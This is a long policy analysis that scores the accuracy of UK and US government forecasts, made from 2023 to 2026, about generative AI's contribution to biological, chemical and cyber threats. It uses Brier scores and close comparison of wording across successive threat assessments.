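The statement that other barriers "will persist" is an unqualified forecast with no probability attached, and the low completion rates in the Massachusetts trial suggest it was right. The UK government presented the claim that these barriers "have been falling" as established fact, but scholars such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dispute it. The final claim is worded with "could", so it is compatible with any outcome.

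The entry on weapons gave no probability, although the entry on cyber-attacks in the same list ended by judging generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The government could have made a similar judgment about weapons, for example that generative AI was unlikely to enable a person without scientific training to produce a biological weapon by 2025. On the public record, that judgment would have been correct, and it would have given ministers much more information.

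The forecast does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that officials had little evidence, because no study published by October 2023 had properly compared chatbots with ordinary internet search. Another is that officials may hold firmer judgments about terrorists and weapons in classified papers. Nobody can score the accuracy of the forecast on its gravest subject.

The same is true of the statement about terrorists. According to the forecast, generative AI had "the potential" in the period to 2025 to improve terrorist capabilities in propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning. That potential could exist even if no terrorist used it. The list also combines activities of very different difficulty, so a few AI-written recruitment leaflets would seem to confirm a statement that also covers weapons development.

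### Biotechnology and the risk after 2025

In its 2023 forecast, the UK government concluded there was a realistic possibility that by 2025 generative AI would accelerate some of the technologies it converges with. It named quantum computing, new materials, telecommunications and biotechnology.

The event probably happened in biotechnology, and may have begun before the forecast was published. Annex B defines generative AI as systems that can create new content. The discussion paper reported that specialised AI tools, such as RFdiffusion, could already generate new proteins with single simple functions. By late 2024, general-purpose models were also producing workable laboratory protocols.

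This is not proof, because a new protein or a good protocol does not show that a whole field is moving faster. Nobody has measured how quickly biotechnology would have advanced without generative AI. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science was still writing mostly about what "could" follow from the convergence of AI with other technologies. The claim still seems probably true, which suggests that a chance of 40 to 50 per cent was somewhat too low.

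According to the forecast, increases in risk from this convergence would "likely be felt beyond 2025". This might mean that people would feel little of the risk before 2026, or only that they would feel some of it later. The forecast has no end date under the second reading, and "felt" needs a definition under either.

Events so far fit the first reading. Anthropic extended its concern from beginners to skilled researchers only with its newest models, and skilled researchers are the people most likely to benefit from a merger of AI and biotechnology. The Stanford virus that generative AI helped design also came to public attention in 2026. The forecast's timing may therefore have been about right, but the sentence includes no event that could prove it wrong.

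The forecast ranked digital risks, such as fraud, cyber-attacks and abusive images, as the most likely to occur by 2025 and the most damaging. This ranking does not mention biology, but it implies that biological attacks ranked lower. It has held up well. By the end of 2025 there were documented cases of AI-assisted espionage and fraud, but no publicly known AI-assisted biological attack.

### Checkable statements outside biology

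Few of the forecast's claims about biology can be scored, but several of its other claims are specific enough to check. These give some indication of how accurate the forecast was in general.

The 2023 forecast rated it highly unlikely that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. This proved correct, as closed models have consistently led, according to the Government Office for Science. However, it estimates that an equally capable open model now follows about three months later, a shorter gap than the AI Security Institute had estimated.

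The forecast correctly placed open models behind closed ones, but predicting the size of the gap would have been more useful. It treated open models as a risk because malicious users can exploit them where safeguards are weak. A delay of a few months gives little protection against that, and the Government Office for Science itself describes three months as almost nothing for adoption by society.

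The judgment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking also holds, but by a smaller margin. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people did the rest. The forecast does not define "fully automate" as either completing a single attack from start to finish or automating hacking as a whole, and a reader who interprets "fully" more loosely could count it as a near miss.

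The UK government's 2023 forecast also described a slowdown in technological progress before 2025 as unlikely. One measure of progress is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a leading model can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures showing a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180. These figures cover only one kind of work and run slightly past 2025, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

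The UK government was also almost certain that open-source models would improve and that companies would release larger, more capable language models. Both happened, as almost everyone had expected.

Some of the other statements cannot be checked. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* rated it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI at the same rate as the general population, but nobody has reliable figures for criminals. It also rated it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into companies' progress, which would be false only if some government had full insight. And it said that synthetic media "could" make up a "large proportion" of online content by 2026, without giving a probability or saying how much would count as large.

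### The scores

The table gives Brier scores for the six statements with a reasonably clear outcome, using the midpoint of each range. Lower is better.

| Event | Yardstick word | Probability used | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Open-source models improve | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
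| Companies release larger, more capable language models | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Open-source models overtake leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 0.15 | No | 0.0225 |
| Progress in AI slows | Unlikely | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.034** |

An average of 0.034 looks excellent. The choice of the midpoint does not matter much here, because the average is about 0.02 using the end of each range that most favors the forecasters and about 0.05 using the opposite end.

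Still, the result is weak evidence of skill. If all six probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, the chance of every one going the expected way would have been about 39 per cent:

0.975³ × 0.85 × 0.70² ≈ 0.39

In that case, the expected average score would have been about 0.10. The government's forecasters did better than that. They may have been too cautious or just lucky, and six results are too few to tell which. A reckless forecaster who had put 99 per cent on each of the six outcomes would have scored 0.0001, which is much better, without knowing any more about AI.

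The events are not independent either. If AI progress had stalled in 2024, the forecasts about its pace and about better models would probably have failed together. The table therefore largely records one correct prediction, that existing trends would continue.

With so few items, a single disputed verdict can also change the average substantially. If a strict judge counted a campaign with 80 to 90 per cent automation as fully automated hacking, that forecast would score 0.49 instead of 0.09, and the average would triple to about 0.10.

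Only one of the six statements concerns physical attacks, and it was among the safest predictions. Counting the biotechnology forecast, which had a probability of 0.45, as a success raises the average score to 0.072. Counting it as a failure would give 0.058. The two results are close because a forecast near 50 per cent scores about the same whether or not it comes true. Good scores on open-source software and the pace of AI do not show that the same officials could judge a terrorist group's chances of success in a laboratory.

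### The discussion paper

The main discussion paper was more cautious and more detailed about biology than its annex. Outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano, reviewed and commented on the paper but did not endorse it. The government stated that the paper was not its policy.

The paper states that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk. It describes the effect of existing systems as "still limited" and says that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work, though near-future advances in AI and laboratory automation could lower some of them. Its introduction to misuse repeats the weaker version of Annex B's claim about less sophisticated attackers, which refers to lower barriers.

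The forecast said that future AI models would "likely" have more knowledge, better reasoning and a greater ability to form complex plans. Later models had all three. It also reported that some people expected AI to make experimental instructions more accessible by generating images and video. Part of the progress here came instead from models becoming able to comment on users' own photographs.

According to the biology section, it was unclear whether AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this. This was the section's most useful point, because policymakers could learn from it which experiment to wait for, and they could not learn that from Annex B. Researchers began to fill the gap three months later, starting with RAND's comparison.

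The discussion paper also covers biological design tools, which Annex B does not mention. It notes that developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult, and that general-purpose AI could give instructions to specialised tools and make them accessible to more people. Developers have since begun adding chat interfaces to design tools, much as the paper described.

CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* said that AI could "even assist terrorists in planning biological or chemical attacks" and was "likely" to help create faster and larger cyber-attacks by 2025. Annex B's entry on cyber-attacks states only that people can use AI in this way, so the article gave the cyber-attack claim a probability that the forecasters had not.

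### Scenarios to 2030

The other annex, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and wrote five scenarios for 2030.

In the scenario "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers make a breakthrough in the late 2020s by combining several AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks on their own. They release these agents with few safeguards. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure become more frequent and severe. In 2030, intelligence services start to learn of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with these tools. The scenario does not include the outcome of their attempts.

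This is the most specific statement about terrorists and biological weapons in the three papers, but it is not a forecast. The annex it comes from stresses that "scenarios are not predictions" and gives no probabilities. It argues that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and can leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance. The other annex, published the same day, does give probabilities.

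The scenarios also can't be read as a guide to what is likely, because the office chose them for their value in testing policies rather than for their probability. It began with five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

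The Government Office for Science also assumed that the British government would take no new action, and it deliberately left out any largely favourable future. A fuller version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), scored the "Unpredictable advanced AI" world 5 out of 5 for capability and access and 1 out of 5 for safety and international cooperation. The office warned that it might have missed some evidence because experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit, and that parts could soon become dated.

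In another of the 2023 scenarios, "AI disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. By 2026, AI was already more capable than that. When the Government Office for Science rewrote the scenarios that June, even the slowest had AI writing nearly all software code by 2030. The office again declined to estimate how likely each scenario was.

The technical part of the terrorism scenario also arrived early, though not in the way the scenario described. Capable AI agents existed by 2026, but commercial laboratories led their development and open-source developers followed closely. In 2023, most of the experts the office consulted expected that open models would not catch up, mainly because their developers lacked money and computing power. Open models did stay behind, but the experts had based their reasoning on academics and volunteers, and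 several of the developers that came closest were Chinese companies with considerable resources.

No publicly known event has so far matched the part of the scenario about terrorists, but the scenario extends to 2030. Because that part concerns what intelligence services learn, it could also come true without the public hearing about it.

In its 2026 update, the office wrote that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and had been found to "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse", citing an Anthropic press release. Readers should treat this statement with care, because Anthropic's stated reason for tightening its biological safeguards in May 2025 was weaker. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out such a risk, not that it had found one.

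### What critics said in 2023

Scientists were divided in their first reactions, collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Many were responding to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's 26 October speech as well as to the papers, and few discussed biology.

Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, objected that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and human extinction distracted people from harms already happening. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought the summit left out most people's concerns. Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, by contrast, was relieved that the papers gave more attention to known, near-term risks than early signs had suggested.

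Cook's complaint correctly predicted which harms would come first, but so did Annex B. It is harder to judge whether the attention to weapons was a distraction, because no one can know what the government would have done otherwise. One point in favour of that attention is that the summit period also produced the government's AI testing institute, whose measurements are now among the best evidence on biological risk. Early work on a harm that has not yet occurred may still be justified if the work takes years.

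Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made a more technical objection. His team's research suggested that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities, meaning skills that models develop without being trained for them. If so, larger models were unlikely to develop such abilities, and companies could deploy these models without worrying about hidden, dangerous abilities.

The practical conclusion now looks wrong. Within two years, models were outscoring virologists on practical questions, and developers were adding safeguards as a precaution. The narrower claim about model size is easier to defend. According to the Government Office for Science, the largest recent gains have come from further training after the initial stage, including training models to work through a problem before answering. Increasing size alone did not produce these gains, but companies had other methods,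 and the risk still grew.

Nicole Wheeler, who studies microbiology and computing at the University of Birmingham, came closest to predicting what happened. Wheeler considered the risks "not over-hyped" and argued that governments should not wait for evidence of harm before acting on emerging dangers. Wheeler thought specialised biological models were then a greater risk than general-purpose ones, but that this would probably change as developers combined text, images and biological data in one system. General-purpose models did become the main focus of companies' biological safeguards in 2025, though largely because they had become better at answering questions and less because they had absorbed biological data.

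In February 2024, a House of Lords committee found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted the government to do more to seize the technology's opportunities and to tackle near-term security and societal risks. This was a reasonable reading of the government's own ranking of risks for the period Annex B covered, since that ranking put digital harms first, but it was a weaker guide to later years because the same forecasters had expected the added risk from biotechnology to arrive after 2025.

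## The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessments, 2023 to 2026

The British government made its forecast once, but the US intelligence agencies publish their judgments every year, so readers can see whether the agencies strengthened, weakened or dropped a statement between editions. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) and its 2024, 2025 and 2026 successors cover the period in which AI and biological weapons became a public concern. Three of the four editions have a general passage on new biological dangers, and none of those passages mentions AI.

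### What the assessment is

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Annual Threat Assessment. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, prepares it with the other intelligence agencies. The published text is unclassified, and the council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

The stated focus of all four editions is the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly during the next year. They may also cover problems that need attention now to prevent worse ones later. The 2023 and 2024 editions state that they are not an exhaustive list of global challenges.

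Each edition has a cut-off date for information. For the 2023 edition, which ODNI (2023) published on 8 March, it was 18 January, about seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was too early for the edition to reflect the debate about chatbots and biology. The 2026 edition had a cut-off of 14 March, so it could reflect the virology tests and stricter company safeguards of 2025, but not the possible misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026.

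### One sentence over four years

The agencies' main statement about new biological dangers is a single sentence that lists the same four technologies each time it appears: bioinformatics (computer analysis of biological data), synthetic biology (the redesign of organisms), nanotechnology and genomic editing. The agencies call them dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

| Edition | What advances in these technologies could do | Where the sentence appears |
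|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "could enable development of novel biological weapons that complicate detection, attribution, and treatment" | Health security |
| 2024 | "could enable development of novel biological threats" | Weapons of mass destruction |
| 2025 | No equivalent | None |
| 2026 | "could lead to novel biological threats", or make accidental releases more likely | Weapons of mass destruction |

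The 2023 assessment was the most specific. It was about biological weapons and gave three reasons why new ones would be worse than old ones. The 2024 assessment replaced "weapons" with the broader word "threats" and omitted the three reasons. The 2026 assessment also dropped the word "rapid" from the description of the advances and added the risk of accidents.

The idea missing from the 2024 sentence returned in a different part of ODNI's 2026 edition, which describes states with chemical or biological weapons programmes as developing capabilities meant to make attacks harder to detect, treat or attribute. The 2023 edition had presented this only as a possibility. The 2026 claim covers chemical and biological programmes together, so it could rest mainly on evidence about chemical ones.

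ODNI's 2025 edition has no version of the sentence and mentions none of the four technologies. It treats biotechnology mostly as an economic matter, describing China's plan to expand the biology-based part of its economy to $3.3 trillion and its efforts to collect genetic data at home and abroad. A separate passage on biosecurity covers the origins of Covid-19 and American dependence on Chinese medicines.

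The smaller changes probably mean little, since "enable development of" and "lead to" are nearly synonymous and officials often change words for style when revising an old text. The list of technologies is more informative because it stayed the same for three years, while AI models went from trailing experts to outscoring them on biology questions. Analysts seem to have carried the sentence forward without reconsidering it.

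### Where AI appears

In 2023 the agencies discussed AI and biotechnology together at the start of their section on technology. They wrote that new technologies, particularly these two, were spreading faster than companies and governments could prevent dangerous outcomes. They expected emerging technologies to converge and thought this was "likely" to produce breakthroughs that nobody could foresee by looking at one field alone. Those breakthroughs "could" lead to asymmetric threats, which are ways for a weaker opponent to harm a stronger one.

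ODNI's 2024 edition connected AI and biotechnology a little more closely. It referred to the convergence of "these" technologies, which in context means mainly those two. But its one example of the asymmetric threats that might follow was advanced drones.

The same edition contains the only explicit link between AI and a chemical or biological weapon in the passages on technology and weapons. The agencies listed "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons" among the possible unintended consequences of AI, after deepfakes and misinformation. They did not explain why they named chemical weapons and left out biological ones. The reason may lie in the next few lines, which describe how AI models speed up drug discovery by predicting how a compound will behave in the body. Such models could, in principle, also predict whether a compound will be harmful. In early 2024 this idea was more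 familiar than AI design of organisms, and the agencies could raise it without judging what beginners can do in a laboratory.

The 2025 assessment mentioned AI only in its chapters on China and Russia. The agencies thought China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military probably planned to use large language models for deception and fake news. They described Russia as using AI for deepfakes and anti-drone equipment. The assessment still mentioned AI and biotechnology together, but only in lists of industries that China wanted to lead.

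The 2026 edition has a separate section on AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies treated AI far more prominently than in the two previous years. The section says that AI has already influenced the choice of targets in recent wars and has "the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", but it does not specify which weapons.

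The sentence about novel biological threats comes several pages later, in the section on weapons of mass destruction, which never mentions AI. The AI section doesn't mention biology either. A reader could infer from the two sections that AI may help to design biological weapons, and some of the analysts may well believe this, but it would be wrong to quote that inference as a finding of the intelligence agencies.

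The agencies paired AI with biotechnology in their 2023 and 2024 assessments but with quantum computing in 2026, even though the evidence connecting AI and biology had grown over those years. The 2026 edition mentions biotechnology only in the sentence about novel threats.

However, bioinformatics already includes a good deal of machine learning, so the analysts may have thought their list covered biological design tools. If so, the agencies have been warning about one of the two routes to harm since 2023 without using the term AI. The list would still leave out chatbots that explain laboratory work to beginners, which have been the main public concern.

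### Biological weapons as a matter for states

The agencies' firmer judgments on biological weapons are about particular governments. In 2024 they wrote that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea probably still had the ability to produce and use pathogens and toxins. The agencies use "probably" for a 55 to 80 per cent chance.

The 2025 edition discussed the four countries separately and usually treated chemical and biological weapons as a single subject. It described the threat from Russia as expanding. The agencies judged that Iran "very likely" aimed to continue research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes, and that North Korea might use such weapons in a conflict or a clandestine attack. They wrote that China "most likely" had relevant capabilities, but used "probably" in both 2024 and 2026. "Most likely" is not one of the agencies' standard terms, so readers cannot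 tell whether they had become more confident in 2025 or only changed their wording.

By 2026, the assessments no longer listed Iran among the countries that probably have the knowledge and ability to make biological weapons. The agencies wrote instead that, before the American-led military campaign began in late February, Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive biological research. They also judged that most states with chemical or biological programmes had developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings, although some had pursued large-scale battlefield capabilities.

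These judgments are about the present and mostly concern secret programmes, and the public cannot check them. They still matter for AI because biological design tools mostly help users with trained staff and laboratories, which these states have. The 2026 edition describes state programmes as pursuing advanced technologies, such as new industrial processes, that may also support weapons production. That sentence does not mention AI, which would have been an obvious addition.

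The 2025 and 2026 editions both discuss terrorism at length, but neither mentions a terrorist group or a lone attacker seeking biological weapons. In 2026 the agencies described the most likely terrorist attack in the United States as one by a person acting alone, citing a vehicle attack in New Orleans and an attack on a gathering in Colorado. The two editions therefore neither support nor reject the projection that AI will let untrained people make biological weapons.

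### Why the agencies did not connect AI and biology

Secrecy accounts for part of the gap, since it can explain the lack of detail but not the lack of any mention. The agencies would not publish what they know about a foreign laboratory's use of AI, because doing so could expose the source. But a general statement that AI may help people develop biological weapons exposes nothing. The agencies published such a statement about chemical weapons in 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security published a whole report on AI and weapons of this kind that year.

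The focus on states is a better explanation for why the public text does not address what a chatbot can teach a beginner. Analysts who think mainly about government programmes have little reason to ask that question, because those programmes employ experts. But they do have reason to ask what AI can do for the experts, and the public text does not address that either.

The agencies apply the one-year horizon loosely. The 2026 edition projects the number of missiles able to reach the United States in 2035, and its full section on quantum computing warns about a code-breaking machine that no country has yet built. The edition could therefore have included a sentence on AI and biology, even if the agencies did not expect the danger to arrive until 2028.

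Editorial priorities best explain why the 2025 edition omitted the sentence on novel biological threats. Earlier editions had chapters on shared problems such as technology, health and weapons of mass destruction, and the sentence had appeared in one of those chapters. The 2025 edition, the first of President Trump's second term, dropped them and arranged nearly everything by actor, starting with drug cartels. It also left out climate change for the first time in more than a decade, according to the newsletter International Intrigue's *US sounds the alarm with intelligence warning*. The 2026 edition restored both the chapters by subject and the sentence on biological threats.

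The simplest explanation is that the document's outline changed twice, and the sentence was removed and then restored as a result. A change of mind about biology fits the sequence poorly, because the agencies would have had to decide in 2025 that biotechnology was no longer dangerous and then reverse themselves within a year, and they gave no sign of having done so. Politics alone cannot explain the sentence's return, since the same administration was in office for both editions.

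None of this explains why the 2026 edition does not connect the two subjects, although it has a section on each. A likely reason is that specialists in technology and specialists in weapons may have written their sections separately, which can easily omit a topic that spans the two fields. This is a guess, but it fits the unchanged list of technologies and requires no hidden motive.

### Why the sentence cannot be scored

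The sentence about novel biological threats lacks a probability, a date and, just as seriously, a definition of what would count, so no outcome could show that it was wrong. The bacteria-infecting virus that a Stanford team designed with generative AI was novel and biological, but it did not threaten people, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the agencies' claim. A state might also have built a new biological weapon in secret in 2024, in which case the sentence came true without the public knowing.

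The claim about convergence in the 2023 and 2024 editions is only slightly better. The agencies gave breakthroughs a probability by calling them "likely", but they gave no date. They also gave no probability that breakthroughs would lead to threats, saying only that this "could" happen.

The agencies can make much more precise projections, as they did for China's most advanced aircraft carrier. In the 2024 edition they expected China to commission the ship that year, which did not happen. In the 2025 edition they judged that it would "likely" be ready to enter service during 2025, and China commissioned it that November. If "likely" is taken as 0.675, the midpoint of the American range for the term, the second projection has a Brier score of about 0.11. The first has no score because "expected" is not one of the standard terms, but readers can still see that it was wrong and that the analysts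 corrected it.

An aircraft carrier is easier to forecast than a biological weapon because satellites can photograph shipyards. Even so, the agencies could have made a forecast about biological attacks that a member of Congress could check a year later, such as this invented example: "It is very unlikely that any government will publicly report a biological attack planned with AI before March 2027."

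### What the silence implies

The agencies have left out dangers that plainly still exist, so the absence of a warning does not mean they expect nothing to happen. Defense One pointed out that the 2026 section on AI omits disinformation, although both previous editions had described Russian or Chinese use of AI to deceive people.

The silence is still weak evidence about what the agencies thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies which expected a serious AI-assisted biological threat within a year would have an 80 per cent chance of warning about it in public. Suppose also that agencies which did not expect one would have a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the idea anyway, as a distant possibility. A reader who began with even odds between the two should, after finding no mention, put the chance that the agencies expected the threat at about 22 per cent:

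0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22

The answer depends on the invented numbers. If secrecy would nearly always prevent a public warning, the absence of one is very weak evidence of what the agencies believed. The calculation also concerns only their beliefs, and they may have had no good information about what a small group was doing with a downloaded model. The 2026 edition describes a related difficulty, which is that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect new weapons programmes.

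American intelligence agencies publicly warned about biotechnology in three of the four years and about AI in all four, but in their passages on biological weapons they expressed no view on what the two might do together. The assessments therefore support neither the claim that the agencies examined AI-enabled biological attacks and found the risk small, nor the claim that their sentence on "novel biological threats" was a warning about AI.

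### The Defense Intelligence Agency

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gives Congress a separate yearly statement. In *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, then the agency's director, began by listing AI and biotechnology among the fields that were "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict". He predicted, without specifying a weapon or a date, that innovation would speed up in the coming years and keep giving adversaries new means to threaten American interests. A year later a new director, Adams, repeated the opening almost word for word in *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*.

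Both directors were more definite about drones. They expected the threat from unmanned systems to grow as the technology merged with AI and other fields, and they attributed this growth to low cost, ease of use, better range and the difficulty of working out what a drone's operator intends. The wider intelligence community chose the same pairing in 2024 to illustrate what the convergence of new technologies might bring. Military analysts have seen drones change the war in Ukraine, so they can explain how the threat works and support the explanation with evidence, whereas for AI and biology they had, at most, test scores and laboratory trials.

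Adams wrote that China "most likely" has capabilities relevant to biological weapons, repeating a sentence from the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment. Adams also named AI and biotechnology among the technologies that China wants to dominate because they will be a basis for future civil and military innovation. This claim about China's ambitions is a reason to watch Chinese research in both fields, but it is not a projection about weapons.

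Outside readers have also treated these statements as political documents. *Global threat report reveals Trump's strategic priorities*, an opinion column in Arab News, took the 2025 statement as an early view of how the new administration saw the world. The repeated opening suggests that this reading has limits, since at least some of the text was carried over from the previous year's statement.

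### The October 2026 task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. This put the official who oversees the Annual Threat Assessment in charge of AI policy as well. Clayton had appeared before the Senate for a confirmation hearing less than three months earlier. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

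Early reports described a task force with a broader focus than foreign threats and weapons, despite the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reported Trump's statement that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Neither description is a projection about biological threats. The clearest public warning about AI and biological weapons from a senior intelligence official that month came from the head of Britain's MI5.

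An intelligence director who deals with AI companies every week, as Clayton does, will hear about their biological safeguards and may ask analysts to cover the subject in the next Annual Threat Assessment. But Clayton is also responsible for AI policy and so has an interest in how dangerous AI appears. That will make it harder for readers to tell whether a new warning, or another omission, reflects the analysts' judgment or the policy.

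## US reviews of 2024 and 2025: Homeland Security and the National Academies

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 commissioned two reviews of how AI might affect biological weapons, a subject the Annual Threat Assessments did not address. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its report in April 2024, and the National Academies published theirs in March 2025. The DHS report is a general warning and is hard to check. The National Academies described what AI tools could not yet do and listed the developments that would change this, so readers can compare their findings with what has happened since.

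### What the order asked for

CSET explains that the order told DHS to assess how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, identify which kinds of model posed the greatest risks, and recommend rules and safety tests. The order also asked the National Academies, through the Defense Department, to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks.

According to GovCIO Media's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, the Defense Department's task singled out generative models trained on biological data. That category covers biological design tools but not ordinary chatbots. However, the order's definition of a potentially dangerous model, quoted in a commentary by the research centre CNAS (2023), included models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. Of the two reviews, only the DHS report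 had a task broad enough to cover that risk.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later, the National Academies published their answer to the question the order had prompted.

### The Homeland Security report

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report. The department released excerpts in late April 2024 and the full text in late June, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

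The Department of Homeland Security's main warning was that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping attackers plan and carry out CBRN attacks, as Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) reported. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the department also wrote that AI tools might significantly change the threats to the country "over time", including the likelihood of a successful attack.

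Neither statement has a probability or a deadline, so neither can turn out false. Barr (2024) covered the April excerpts in an ABC News article, *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, and reported that AI "will" make such attacks easier, where the department had written "may".

The Department of Homeland Security said that public AI tools could make it easier to find information on how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, but the department was concerned about cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely and might hide their identities. It also thought that known gaps in American biological and chemical security rules, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not.

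The report relied heavily on consultation. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024) that staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. MeriTalk reported that they also consulted the Department of Energy and outside organisations that test models. Those consulted knew the technology well, but the developers had a commercial interest in the conclusions. In early 2024 there was little experimental evidence to check these opinions against, and RAND's comparison of attack plans had come out only in January.

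According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the department found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented answers and relied on doubtful data. The department expected further development to make them more accurate, but did not say when. This projection has held up so far for at least one kind of tool. In its spring 2026 review of the field, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that protein design tools had continued to improve.

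Two former officials interviewed by Barr drew different conclusions from the April excerpts. Javed Ali, who had coordinated counterterrorism at the National Security Council, thought it unclear whether states or groups would use such tools, and expected them to help more with research and design than with manufacture. John Cohen, formerly the department's acting intelligence chief, stressed that terrorists could already use AI to get instructions for weapons and learn about targets. Uplift trials since then fit Ali's view better, because AI has helped beginners much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

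Many of the recommendations concerned access. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the department wanted criteria for keeping sensitive biological data out of public databases that AI could train on, and standard test questions with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. The department also mentioned identity checks for customers of high-risk tools. Anthropic took a similar position on identity checks two years later.

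### When Homeland Security expected the danger

Callahan was more precise about timing in interviews than the department was in the quoted passages of its report. On the podcast in July 2024, Callahan said that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and that the department wanted standards in place now rather than in five years, when there would be more opportunity or risk. In an earlier interview with FedScoop, Callahan had said that the move from the screen to real life was "probably" a risk for three to five years ahead.

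That period runs from 2027 to 2029 if counted from mid-2024, so nobody can check the estimate yet. Checking it will be hard even then, because Callahan did not say what event would show that the risk had arrived. A published trial in which AI clearly helped beginners complete difficult laboratory work would be one reasonable sign. An attack would be another, but the absence of an attack would be only weak evidence that the risk had not arrived.

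The statement that AI had "not yet" made a threat easier to create is compatible with the report's finding that AI lowers the barrier to designing new molecules if "creating" means physical production. In Nover's GZERO Media interview, *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan said that physically making these weapons "remains hard" and that many steps lie between an idea and its execution. Callahan also called any attack with such weapons a low-probability, high-impact event.

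Callahan told the podcast that the office had faced closure while its staff were working on the report, and that the report demonstrated the office's value. That is some reason to suspect the office of inflating the threat. But Callahan also said that the work had left the head of the office less worried about AI than before, which an official trying to save the office by frightening Congress would be unlikely to volunteer.

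### The yearly Homeland Threat Assessments

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also publishes a yearly threat assessment, which resembles the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment but concentrates on dangers inside the United States. *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* came out in September 2023, about seven weeks before the executive order, and covered the following year.

The edition's short passage on CBRN threats describes them as persisting into 2024, partly because laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens were spreading around the world, but projects that deliberate use against the United States "will likely be limited". This is a better projection than those in the longer 2024 report because it gives a time period and uses a standard probability word. No CBRN attack caused mass casualties in the United States during that period, so on any ordinary reading the projection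 was right. With "likely" set at the midpoint of the American range, the projection's Brier score would be about 0.11. But "limited" is undefined and could cover several small attacks.

According to the same passage, the growing connection between AI and scientific research, "especially in biotech", raises the potential for people to create new chemical compounds that endanger public health, on purpose or by accident. The sentence does not mention new organisms, despite its reference to biotech. Five months later, the intelligence agencies also connected AI only with chemical weapons.

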